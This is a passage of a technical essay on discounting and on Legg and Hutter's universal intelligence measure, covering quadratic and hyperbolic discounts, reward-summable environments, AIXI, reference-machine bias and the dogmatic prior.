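| Power, with exponent p above 1 | k^(−p) | about (2^(1/(p−1)) − 1)k | about 300 (p = 1.5) |
| Near-harmonic | 1/(k ln² k) | about k² | about 10,000 |

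Hutter favours quadratic discounting because it doesn't require a lifetime m or a discount factor γ, each of which fixes one time scale for every environment. Legg and Hutter also find it promising, and note that it resembles how people plan, since someone aged k seldom plans more than about another k years ahead.

A growing horizon also solves the problem of the agent that stops exploring. In the earlier bandit example, the best-scoring agent at γ = 0.9 never tries the unknown option. With quadratic weights, the best-scoring agent keeps to the known option at first and tries the unknown one once, in cycle 25 or 26 (the two tie). If the chance of success were 1% instead of 10%, it would wait until about cycle 295. It eventually makes the trial because the reward lost in one wasted cycle shrinks compared with all the reward still ahead. Hutter reports more generally that in bandit problems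 and in ergodic environments with finitely many states, quadratic discounting leads to agents that eventually do as well as if they had known the environment from the start.

The drawback is that the best action now depends on the agent's age as well as its situation, so an algorithm has to learn what to do at every age. Proofs are also harder. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results on a general learning agent from geometric discounting to other time-consistent discounts, but only to those that fall faster than a geometric sequence. This excludes quadratic and power discounts, which fall more slowly.

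### What a growing horizon still presupposes

Quadratic discounting has no γ, but it depends on which cycle counts as the agent's first. That cycle gets half of the total weight, whether it lasts a second or a year, which is why the agent in the waiting environment settled for 1/2. If the same offer had first appeared after the agent had run for 100 cycles, the agent would have waited until the eighth cycle of the offer and earned 7/8. If it had first appeared after 1,000 cycles, the agent would have waited until the 23rd.

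This may be reasonable behaviour for an ageing agent, but it is awkward in a score, as the quick learner and the explorer show. Under quadratic discounting, only 1/81 of the weight lies after cycle 80, so the explorer's value is 0.2 + 0.8/81, or about 0.21, almost exactly what it gets at γ = 0.95. But if the clock had started 1,000 cycles before the test, about 93% of the remaining weight would lie after the explorer's 80 bad cycles, and it would score 0.94 against the quick learner's 0.90. The ranking flips when the clock starts about 560 cycles before the test. Quadratic discounting was meant to remove the need to choose a time scale, but choosing when the clock starts has the same effect.

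The result also depends on the exponent. If the weights are k^(−p) and the clock starts with the test, the explorer outscores the quick learner only if p is below about 1.027. At p = 1.1 the quick learner still scores higher, even though an agent of age k has a horizon of about 1,000k cycles. Nothing about general intelligence determines whether p should be 2 or 1.01.

One interpretation gives both numbers a meaning. The agent faces a constant but unknown death rate, which leads to the survival formula (β/(β+t))^α. Apart from a shift in the date, this formula is a power discount with exponent α. An agent is time-consistent if it sets its weights once, at a fixed starting date, and updates its estimate of the risk as it survives. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, its estimate of the death rate at time t is α/(β+t), roughly as if it had started out having seen α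 deaths in β cycles. The paper also proves that α must be above 1, since otherwise an agent with a steady positive reward would have an infinite value.

I think this is the best defence of a growing horizon, and it works well when the scorer has such beliefs about how long a system will last. But it doesn't remove the time scale, because β is a number of cycles, and someone who wants to compare agents across all environments has no mortality data for setting β.

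Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) calls the choice of horizon the only significant arbitrariness in its theory of an ideal agent, and prefers another discount, which gives cycle k the weight 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints k. The resulting horizon grows faster than any computable function. A designer who wants a less patient agent can still get one by making later rewards smaller. But program lengths depend on the programming language, so the designer must choose a language instead of an exponent. Legg and Hutter adopt none of these discounts and bound the total reward instead.

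### The far future and the long-run average

If the trouble comes from the start of the agent's life, one could score the agent late in life instead. The score would be the discounted value of all rewards from cycle k onwards, divided by the sum of the remaining weights, in the limit as k goes to infinity. Hutter proves that if this limit and the limit of the average reward both exist, they are equal. This holds for any bounded sequence of rewards and any discount whose weights never increase and have a finite sum. Both methods give the explorer 1.0 and the quick learner 0.9, even at γ = 0.5.

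The proof splits a non-increasing sequence of weights into layers of constant weight, each covering the cycles from k up to some later cycle. The discounted value is then a mixture of ordinary averages over stretches of different lengths. The weights must not increase, because otherwise they could be concentrated on particular rewards. For example, if the rewards alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 and the weights are 0 in the cycles with reward 1, the discounted value is 0 while the average is 1/2.

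Either limit can exist without the other. If the rewards are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, the average converges to 1/2, but the geometric value is 1/(1+γ) just before a 1 and γ/(1+γ) just before a 0. At γ = 0.9, it alternates between 0.53 and 0.47. The swings are larger if the runs get longer, as in one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on. The average still converges to 1/2, but the geometric value swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 because the runs eventually become much longer than the agent's fixed horizon. The quadratic value converges to 1/2 because its horizon grows fast enough to cover more and more runs.

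The reverse happens if each run is twice as long as the one before (one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s, and so on). The average keeps moving between 1/3 and 2/3. The near-harmonic discount has a horizon that grows faster than the agent's age, so it covers more and more of these runs, and its value converges to 1/2. The quadratic value moves between 1/3 and 2/3, as the average does. Hutter proves that if the horizon grows in proportion to age or faster, the discounted value converges whenever the average does. If the horizon grows in proportion to age or more slowly, the average converges whenever the discounted value does. For power discounts, including the quadratic one, either both converge or neither does.

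The theorem means that we don't have to settle on the right discount for the far future when scoring agents, because every discount that yields a score agrees with average reward whenever the average exists. But the far-future score also has the main flaw of average reward. In the waiting environment, it is 0 for every agent, including those that collected their reward.

### Experiments with other discounts

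*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tests several discount functions in one small environment. In every cycle the agent could take a reward of 4, or pass up these rewards for six cycles in a row and receive 1,000 at the end. The agent knew the environment and planned by sampling possible futures, so differences in learning did not affect the results. Over 200 cycles, the patient policy earned 33,000 and the impatient one 792.

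With geometric discounting, the agent was impatient for γ up to 0.4 and patient from 0.6 upwards, and it always followed its plan. With hyperbolic discounting at κ = 1.8, it planned in every cycle to take the reward of 4 once more and then start on the six steps, but it never started them. With a power discount of exponent 1.01, it took the small rewards for about 100 cycles, then mixed the two policies, and finally became fully patient, earning a total reward of 15,412.

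These behaviours match the theory, but the parameters don't fit the paper's formulas. By those formulas, the power agent should go for the 1,000 from the first cycle, and the hyperbolic agent should start to procrastinate only when κ reaches about 8. Lamont and colleagues also report that the agent became patient when κ rose above 1.8, although a higher κ should make it less patient. The planning algorithm or the code may be responsible. The experiment demonstrates procrastination well but is weak evidence about which discounts cause it.

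*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* tests hyperbolic weights with a fixed starting date on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent can spend its income for an immediate reward or invest it for later interest. It spends at first and invests later, once its survival has lowered its estimate of the risk of dying. An agent with geometric discounting makes no such switch. The hyperbolic agent's switch is part of the best plan from the beginning, so its preferences change with age without being inconsistent.

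Ko and Huh measured how closely different algorithms come to a known solution when the discount isn't geometric. In one setting of a five-dimensional control task with this kind of survival discount, PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, had an average error of 0.251, and their own method had an average error of 0.0145. On an investment task with ordinary hyperbolic discounting, where the known solution is an equilibrium between the agent's selves at different ages, PPO's error in how much to consume was 0.466 and their method's was 0.0035. Each figure is an average over ten runs. Their method had an advantage, because it can compute gradients through a simulator of the task, while PPO learns only from trial and error. Still, the results suggest that adapting standard algorithms to these discounts takes more than changing the discount weights.

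*Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) reports the largest test of time consistency. It builds on a 2019 method from Fedus and colleagues, which uses the fact that a hyperbolic discount is a mixture of many geometric ones. The agent learns a separate value for each of ten discount factors and combines them. In the older method the proportions of the mixture never change, so the agent in effect restarts its hyperbolic discount at every step. Moghimi and colleagues multiply each component's share by its own γ after every step and rescale the shares, so the agent keeps weighing future rewards against each other as it did at the start. The shares of the components with a low γ shrink, so the agent becomes more far-sighted as the game goes on, up to the limit set by the highest γ.

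They trained agents on 50 Atari games for 40 million frames each, with three runs per game and κ = 0.05. The time-consistent agent did better than the following alternatives in most games:

| Compared with | Games won, of 50 | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The older method | 39 | 18.1% |
| The older method, with the time as an extra input | 33 | 8.0% |
| Ten discount factors, acting on the highest | 36 | 17.0% |
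| A single γ of 0.99 | 40 | 51.3% |

The second row is the fairest test because both agents know how much time has passed. The advantage is smaller there, so part of the gain over the older method probably came from knowing the elapsed time. The agents in the last two rows didn't have this information either. Three runs per game is also few for Atari, where results vary a lot between runs. Still, a lead in 33 of 50 games is decent evidence that keeping to the original weights helps.

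The same paper includes a financial task in which an agent can pay for one goal halfway through or save for a later goal worth twice as much. Over 30 periods, the hyperbolic agent bought the early goal in 44% of simulations, and a geometric agent with γ = 0.99 did so in 28%. Moghimi and colleagues attribute this difference to the preference reversals of hyperbolic discounting, but greater impatience could explain much of it. When planning at the start, the hyperbolic agent, with κ = 0.05, gives the later goal 70% of the earlier goal's discount weight, while the geometric agent gives it 86%. A geometric agent with γ of about 0.977 would also give it 70%.

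In the Atari games, Moghimi and colleagues compared the agents by the rewards they collected, after limiting the size of each reward, rather than by hyperbolic value. Their results are therefore about which discount trains a better player, and don't settle which discount, if any, should be used to measure how good the player is.

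## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, which bounds total reward instead of discounting it

Each discount so far depends on a choice that the definition of intelligence doesn't determine, such as γ, an exponent or the starting time. Legg and Hutter want a measure without such a choice. They count every reward in full, however late it comes, but include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1.

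The psychologists' definitions of intelligence that Legg and Hutter collected mostly describe someone dealing with an environment they don't fully know in advance and trying to succeed at something in it. Legg and Hutter start with a one-sentence definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005) uses almost the same words, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts this definition among the closest to a consensus.

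An agent that solves a hard problem immediately may have met it before, and one that takes a very long time may simply have tried everything. Legg and Hutter therefore take intelligence to be the ability to learn as quickly as the problem allows, and they base their treatment of time on this idea.

### A bound in place of a discount

In their analysis, discounting does two jobs. It keeps the sum of rewards finite, and it expresses a preference between earlier and later rewards. A fixed γ does both, but it imposes the same horizon on every environment. Quadratic weights avoid that, and Legg and Hutter raise no objection to them, but they think a simpler and more general solution exists. If an environment can never pay more than 1 in total, whatever the agent does, the sum is finite without any weights. The value of agent π in environment μ is then just its expected total reward:

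V = E(Σ r_i) ≤ 1

Environments that meet this condition are called *reward-summable*. Legg and Hutter suggest viewing the rewards as already including a time preference, which discounting would otherwise supply. Someone who thinks early success matters more can design an environment that gives smaller rewards for later success.

The condition excludes many ordinary tasks unless someone changes their rewards. Legg and Hutter's own Two Coins Game pays up to a dollar per round forever, so it isn't reward-summable. Neither is the task of the quick learner and the explorer.

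### Why simple environments count for more

Legg and Hutter's measure includes every reward-summable environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate. Without this restriction, most environments would be infinitely complex, with little structure to learn, and no computer could run a test in them. The environments can still involve chance, because a computer can calculate the probabilities of a coin toss without predicting the toss.

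This leaves infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, appealing to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that intelligence tests already rely on it. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four terms, then 58. The test counts 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler.

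An intelligent choice can still turn out badly. In another of their examples, a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or No?". The player gets the note for a "yes" and loses it for a "no". After a few rounds an intelligent player always answers "yes", not knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who says "yes" in round 13. A dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern may survive by luck. Legg and Hutter want to score agents by how well their choices would turn out on average, so that the dim player doesn't score higher.

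Legg and Hutter measure simplicity with *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them in a loop. The shortest program for a typical random string is about as long as the string itself. Legg and Hutter number all computable environments, and K(μ) is the complexity of environment μ's number. The programs run on a fixed *reference machine*, in effect a programming language, and choosing a different machine can change how agents rank.

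Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so μ gets the weight 2^(−K(μ)). An environment with a complexity of 20 bits therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one with 30 bits. The *universal intelligence* of agent π is the weighted sum of its values over the set E of computable, reward-summable environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V, summed over all μ in E

The weights add up to at most 1, so Υ lies between 0 and 1.

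A complex environment isn't necessarily a difficult one. Legg and Hutter imagine an intricate environment that is hard to predict but always gives the maximum reward, whatever the agent does. They weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because an agent that applies Occam's razor chooses between models of the whole environment, including parts that don't affect its reward.

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome the wide range of environments but reject this weighting. They know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They also object that the word "simple" is vague, but K defines it precisely, so their first point is stronger. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable with infinitely many environments, but that doesn't show that this one reflects how likely each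 environment is to be real.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. Each of the more complex environments has negligible weight, but there are so many more of them that their combined weight could still matter.

### How the measure ranks simple agents

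Legg and Hutter test the definition on a few agents that they can describe exactly. An agent that acts at random is the weakest one that isn't trying to fail. It does well in environments that give high reward whatever it does, but it can't exploit any pattern, so its universal intelligence is low.

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores low. It plays chess extremely well, but chess is a single environment with a complicated description. Even a perfect player gains at most 2^(−K(chess)) from it, and Deep Blue can do nothing useful elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic learner, called the one-step learner here, which keeps a table of the average reward that followed each action after each observation. It takes the action with the highest average 90% of the time and a random action otherwise.

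To show what the one-step learner misses, Legg and Hutter describe an environment with two actions, up and down, and no observations. In cycle k, the agent receives a reward of 2^(−k) if its last two actions differed, and nothing otherwise. The best strategy is to alternate. The agent must act twice before it can receive a reward, so the first reward comes in cycle 3, and an agent that alternates from the start collects 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/4.

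The one-step learner can't represent this pattern, because its table doesn't link an action to the one before. Legg and Hutter's next agent, the two-step learner, bases its table on the last two actions and signals. To succeed here, it must ignore the exact size of past rewards, which never repeats. Legg and Hutter argue that it generally scores higher than the one-step learner, because it can adapt to any regularity that the one-step learner can.

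This argument doesn't account for the time that learning takes. The table below gives the agents' expected total rewards in the alternation environment and in a second environment, where the reward in cycle k is 2^(−k) if the last action was up. The totals hold if untried entries in a learner's table count as 0 and the learner picks at random between equal entries.

| Agent | Pays for alternating | Pays for up |
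|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Random | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| One-step learner | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Two-step learner | 0.14 | 0.27 |

In the alternation environment, the one-step learner does worse than the random agent because it keeps repeating whichever action first earned a reward. The two-step learner does only slightly better than chance. In the second environment, it does worse than the one-step learner because it must learn separately that up is rewarded after up and after down. The few extra mistakes this causes substantially reduce its total reward because rewards halve in every cycle, though they would hardly matter given unlimited time. If these were the only two environments and had equal weights, the two learners would score almost the same. Their order under Υ depends on the other environments, and Legg and Hutter's argument doesn't establish what it is.

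Their other environment is a playground slide. An agent that rests at the bottom in cycle k gets a reward of 2^(−k−4). Climbing gives no reward, but in the next cycle the agent slides down whatever it does, and sliding in cycle k gives 2^(−k). Both learners look only at the next reward, so they stay at the bottom except when a random action sends them up. The final agent in the series adds up its estimates of the next two rewards. Over two cycles starting with cycle k, resting gives (3/32) · 2^(−k), while climbing and then sliding gives (16/32) · 2^(−k). So this agent climbs, and gets about five times as much reward as one that always rests.

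Legg and Hutter accept that such rankings are usually hard to prove for more complicated agents. They also don't know where a human would rank. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain specialises in handling signals from the senses, which is little help in an arbitrary environment.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Suppose someone picks an environment at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights 2^(−K(μ)), and doesn't tell the agent which. The agent's expected total reward is then proportional to Υ. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI maximises this reward by starting with these probabilities and updating them after every observation and reward. It then weighs every possible future by its probability and chooses the action that leads to the highest expected total reward.

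AIXI doesn't need a separate rule for exploring because it tries an unfamiliar action when what it might learn is worth more than the reward it gives up. A specialised agent can beat AIXI on a particular task, but no agent has a higher expected reward under the same weights (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026, *From AGI to ASI*).

AIXI's top score isn't independent evidence for either the agent or the measure, because Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. They also cite a separate result showing that AIXI approaches the best possible performance in any environment where a general agent can do so. That is a better reason to take the measure seriously, but it concerns long-run performance, and a bounded total may leave little reward for the long run.

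### The time preference is still there

In the alternation environment, all the rewards after cycle 10 add up to 2^(−10), or about 0.001. An agent that discovers the pattern only after ten cycles can therefore gain at most about 0.001 from its discovery, out of the nominal total of 1, even if it plays perfectly from then on. That is about 0.4% of the 1/4 that an agent can actually collect. An environment that gave a reward of 1 for every alternation, scored with γ = 0.5, would rank agents in exactly the same way, and its effective horizon would be only 2 cycles.

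The slide example has the same horizon. Suppose the climb took four cycles instead of one. A slide would still earn 16 times as much as a rest in the same cycle, and if rewards didn't shrink, climbing to slide would earn more than three times as much as resting. But because rewards halve every cycle, resting would earn almost twice as much as climbing to slide, and the far-sighted agent should stay at the bottom.

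Legg and Hutter could correctly reply that these are just two environments, and that rewards fade more slowly in others. Allowing this is the main advantage of the bound over a fixed γ. A reward-summable environment can give no reward until cycle 1,000,000 and then give 1 to an agent that has done well. Discounting with γ = 0.95 would reduce that reward to almost nothing, while Υ counts it in full, multiplied by the environment's weight.

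But that weight depends on when the reward arrives. A program for an environment that gives reward only in cycle n has to specify n, which takes about K(n) bits. Among environments that differ only in when they give reward, the weights therefore fall roughly as 2^(−K(n)). This is the discount that Hutter preferred in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. It is still a time preference, though a very patient one, since round numbers such as 1,000,000 have short descriptions.

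We also have to decide how to make an endless task reward-summable. Suppose the coins in the Two Coins Game each land heads with probability 0.9, and an agent guesses 1 for ten rounds before switching permanently to 2. A guess of 1 wins 18% of the time and a guess of 2 wins 81% of the time. If the prizes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the agent's value is about 0.18, hardly more than if it had never switched. If the game instead lasts 100 rounds, with a prize of 0.01 in each, its value is about 0.75. Both versions belong to E, as separate environments with separate weights.

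The quick learner and the explorer raise the same problem. We can multiply their rewards by geometric weights that add up to 1, using γ = 0.95 in one version of the task and γ = 0.999 in another. The quick learner leads by 0.69 in the first version, and the explorer leads by 0.04 in the second. The explorer would score higher over both versions only if the second had about 18 times the weight of the first, which would require a description at least five bits shorter. If the environment instead gave the original rewards until they totaled 1, the quick learner would reach that total in cycle 2 and the explorer in cycle 5, and both would get a perfect score.

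So Υ has no γ, but its ranking of these two agents still depends on how quickly rewards fade in each environment and how much weight each environment gets. Instead of choosing one horizon, Legg and Hutter average over many, with weights set by program length. This is better than applying γ = 0.95 everywhere, and it lets an agent learn from experience how fast rewards are fading and adjust its plans. However, program length has no obvious connection with how patient an intelligent agent should be.

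The bound also doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists in each environment. Hutter's waiting environment is reward-summable, since it gives a single reward that is always below 1. Without a discount, an agent that knows it is in this environment has no best time to act, because the reward keeps growing as it waits. AIXI might still act, because it can't rule out similar environments where the reward disappears, but removing the discount brings back the problem that geometric and quadratic weights had solved.

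### Is the bound realistic?

Legg and Hutter discuss the objection that a real environment may not satisfy their bound. A game designer can limit the points in a game, but the universe has no such limit built in. They reply that a reward is an interpretation of what happens, like the pain a person feels on touching something hot, and not something the universe itself provides. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system, which observes the environment and sends rewards to the agent. The bound would then apply to the goal system and not to physics. They keep the goal system outside the agent because an agent in control of its own rewards could give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. For simplicity, they treat the goal system as part of the environment.

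This is a good answer to the complaint about physics. But a goal system with a limited total still has to divide it between early and late successes, and Legg and Hutter don't say how. They mention geometric or harmonic discounting as a simple way to enforce the bound, which brings back the choice they set out to avoid.

The forum post *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* makes a different objection in its section "Choice of Horizon", calling the bound a constraint that doesn't reflect reality, "and possibly an infinitely important one". A commenter replies that without a bound, one might have to compare infinite total rewards.

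Infinite totals can't rank agents, so the measure needs some limit. But the limit in Υ removes differences that someone may care about. Suppose one environment offers a good life of 100 years and another offers a good life of 10,000 years. After rescaling, each can contribute at most its weight, so the hundredfold difference in length disappears. This may be acceptable in a measure of ability, since a longer task isn't necessarily a better test, but it would be a serious flaw in a measure of how much good an agent achieves.

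Legg and Hutter's measure assumes that someone outside the agent has specified what to reward. In *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, McCane (2026) asks whether this choice has to be arbitrary and proposes a standard reward based on a quantity called intervention complexity.

### Later versions with an explicit discount

Many later papers use the name "Legg-Hutter intelligence" for a slightly different measure. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) puts the factor γ^i back into the formula to make clear that the sum converges, and explains that Legg and Hutter had assumed discounts were built into the rewards. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* also note that the original has no explicit discounting. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* defines the score more generally,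 as the value an agent achieves across any class of environments with any weights.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, multiply the reward in cycle t by a weight γ_t and require only that the weights have a finite sum, which covers both geometric and quadratic discounting. They also replace the sum of rewards with other measures of how good a history is, and prove that an optimal policy exists whenever such a measure is continuous. Continuity roughly means that events in the very distant future can make only a small difference to the measure. A discounted sum of bounded rewards has this property, but the undiscounted total in the waiting environment doesn't, because the agent may collect nearly all of it arbitrarily late.

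By contrast, *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) follows the original and leaves any discounting to the environments. It allows negative rewards and requires every agent's value to exist and lie between −1 and 1. This excludes an environment that always gives rewards of −1, 1, −1, 1 and so on, because the running total never converges.

The choice of version can affect what one can prove. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* argues that it is as hard to get a very low score as a very high one, because replacing each reward r with 1 − r turns an agent that minimises reward into one that maximises it. With an explicit discount, the new rewards are as acceptable as the old ones. But in a reward-summable environment, every cycle that had reward 0 would now have reward 1, and the total would be infinite, so the original measure would need a different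 argument.

### A definition that nobody can compute

No program can calculate K for every string. One can search for shorter and shorter programs that print a given string, but some shorter candidates may still be running, and no general method can tell whether they will eventually print it and stop. The search therefore gives upper limits on K that improve over time, but there is no general way to know when a limit equals the true value. Since Υ uses K for its weights, nobody can compute an agent's exact score from the definition.

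AIXI is even harder to compute. K is at least *limit computable*, which means that some program can keep revising its answer until it settles on the right one, even if nobody can tell when that has happened. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI isn't limit computable. It also shows that a version of AIXI with an infinite horizon is limit computable if we accept an expected reward slightly below the maximum.

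Legg and Hutter defend an uncomputable definition by comparing it with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it contains no significant regularity. No one can check for every regularity, so in practice people run a finite set of tests. If those tests defined randomness, someone could construct a sequence that had an obvious pattern but passed them all, and it would count as random. Similarly, Legg and Hutter want to define intelligence first and then look for better tests of it.

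The comparison is fair, but it means we can't use Υ to determine which of two real systems is more intelligent. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls this the measure's major downside. We can still use Υ to reason about simple agents, and sometimes to prove that one is better than another. Tests with a computable substitute for K can produce numbers, but someone has to choose the substitute and a finite set of environments.

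### The measure in 2026

In June 2026, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg and Hutter, published *From AGI to ASI*, which uses the measure to give two loosely defined terms some grounding. In the paper, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system about as capable as the median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. They place both on a continuous scale of universal intelligence, with AIXI at the top. Because the scale is continuous, they see no need to define exact thresholds.

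They say that their use of the score is "not literal", and they don't calculate it for any system. To make superintelligence more concrete, they compare it with people. The system should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. That standard doesn't depend on K or on a bound on total reward.

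Genewein and colleagues also explain how to compare AIXI with current systems. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a language model's architecture and training method together. A trained model should be compared with a version of AIXI that has seen the same data. Even then, a specialised system may do better on a particular set of benchmarks, and AIXI is certain to do better only once the set of tasks is broad enough.

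They acknowledge that average performance over all computable worlds may not be what matters for building useful systems in this one. One could restrict the measure to tasks humans care about, but a strict restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees.

Their position on time is close to that of the later versions. They write that tasks without a fixed length have no unique optimal trade-off between near and distant rewards, and that AIXI requires someone to choose a horizon or a discounting scheme. In 2007, Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid such an external parameter by bounding the total reward.

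## Environments with one irreversible choice: how the weights decide the ranking

Legg and Hutter's measure has no γ, but its weights depend on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows how much the choice of machine matters, using an environment in which only the first action affects reward. An agent that starts with action α gets a reward of 1 in every cycle, and one that starts with β gets 0.

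Suppose this environment has a weight of 0.999, and all other environments share the remaining 0.001. An agent that starts with α earns 0.999 here and a little more elsewhere, so it scores above 0.999. An agent that starts with β earns nothing here, so it scores below 0.001. No agent scores in between unless it picks its first action at random, an exception that Leike added in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. For example, an agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between α and β scores about 0.5.

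γ has no effect on these scores, because the reward is the same in every cycle. Bounding the total reward doesn't help either, since the environment could pay 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A program that outputs α for ever and ignores everything it observes therefore outranks every learner that happens to begin with β. Learning can't prevent this, because the agent has to choose before it has learned anything.

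### How an environment gets a weight of 0.999

Leike and Hutter use *universal mixtures*, which give every environment in the class a positive weight, with the weights summing to at most 1, and treat the whole collection as a single environment. An agent's universal intelligence is its value in this mixture. If we multiply every weight by 0.001 and then add 0.999 to the weight of one environment, the result is still a universal mixture.

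A reference machine can produce such weights. Take any machine and build a second one that first reads ten bits of its program. If all ten are 0, it runs the rest of the program as the first machine would. Otherwise it runs the environment with the irreversible choice. If we feed it random bits, it runs that environment with probability 1 − 2^(−10), or about 0.999. (This counts all of an environment's programs, which Leike and Hutter allow, and not just the shortest.)

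Every program for the old machine also works on the new one if we put ten zeros in front of it. More generally, a *compiler* lets one machine run another's programs if we add a fixed number of bits to each. Changing the machine therefore changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, a result called the invariance theorem.

The constant has little effect on prediction. If a program predicts a computable sequence of bits using such weights, the number of errors it makes is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity. Ten extra bits of complexity raise that limit by a fixed amount, however long the sequence. But ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024, and that can change a ranking. Suppose agent A has a value of 1 in one environment and 0 in another, while agent B has the opposite values. If the environments' complexities are 20 and 22 bits, A's weighted score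 on this pair is four times B's. A machine that changes each complexity by two bits, to 22 and 20, reverses the order.

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, had already shown how severe the bias can be. On Hibbard's machine, the one-bit program "1" runs an environment of our choice, and the programs for all other environments start with a long string of zeros. The chosen environment has a weight of 1/2, and we can make the combined weight of the others arbitrarily small by adding zeros. An agent's universal intelligence is then almost exactly half its value in the chosen environment. If that environment is chess, Deep Blue easily outscores the simple learners that Legg and Hutter ranked above it.

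Equal weights don't solve the problem. Hibbard considers environments with a limited number of states, gives the same weight to all environments of the same size, and assumes that no environment ever returns to an earlier state. Every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards, because for every environment that gives a certain reward for some action in some state, there is another that gives a different reward there and is otherwise identical. Past observations don't help an agent predict future rewards, so it has nothing to learn. A measure that rewards learning needs unequal weights, and someone has to choose them. Hibbard suggests writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables, so that they resemble the physical world, and setting upper and lower limits on program length.

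### The dogmatic prior

AIXI's initial beliefs about its environment are its *prior*, and a bad prior can make it follow any computable policy. Leike and Hutter call their example of such a prior the *dogmatic prior*.

The construction starts with a policy π, such as always pressing the same button. A punishing environment behaves exactly like the original universal mixture as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. The new mixture gives the punishing environment a weight of 1/2 and the original mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number.

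While AIXI follows π, both parts of this prior predict the same observations and rewards, so AIXI's experience cannot favour either part. With ε = 0.01, it therefore continues to assign a probability of about 0.99 to the claim that any deviation will end all reward. Suppose it expects a value of 0.3 from following π. Deviating is worth at most 0.0099, which is the probability that the claim is false multiplied by the highest possible value. AIXI therefore follows π and never tests the claim. It may deviate only once it expects π to yield ε or less.

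This can make AIXI perform worse than an agent that guesses at random. Suppose the task is to predict random-looking bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer, and π gets every third bit right. With the matching dogmatic prior, AIXI averages 1/3, while random guessing averages 1/2. In a bandit problem, AIXI can get stuck on any option whose reward is more than ε. Looking only one cycle ahead would protect AIXI in the prediction task, because it would then ignore the loss of future rewards. A long horizon usually encourages exploration, but here it makes the threat of losing those rewards effective.

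Leike and Hutter draw three conclusions about universal intelligence:

- If one reference machine supplies AIXI's prior and another supplies the weights for scoring, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. We choose a computable policy that scores badly and give AIXI a prior that makes it follow that policy.
- Even if we leave AIXI's prior alone, we can choose weights that give it a score near 0. We put almost all the weight on an environment where AIXI's own first action leads to 0 for ever and any other first action leads to 1 for ever.
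- Any computable agent can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. If the scoring weights come from the dogmatic prior for "do nothing", then doing nothing is almost the most intelligent behaviour.

AIXI is at the top of the scale, where Genewein and colleagues place it, only if it uses the same weights as the scorer. Each reference machine has its own AIXI, which can rank near the bottom under another machine's weights.

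Leike and Hutter's *indifference prior* gives all agents the same score if only the first m cycles count. If there are two actions, each of the first m bits of a program corresponds to one cycle, and the machine swaps the actions in that cycle if the bit is 1. The bits are random, so the environment receives each action with probability 1/2 whatever the agent does, and no agent can influence its rewards in the first m cycles. This example is more artificial than the dogmatic prior, because the machine has no programs of m bits or fewer, and the result no longer holds if the agent lives longer than m cycles.

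### Ranking agents without weights

We could avoid the problems with weights by comparing agents without them. An agent is *Pareto optimal* if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every agent is Pareto optimal if we consider all computable environments. This weakens an earlier argument for AIXI, that it is Pareto optimal whatever its prior.

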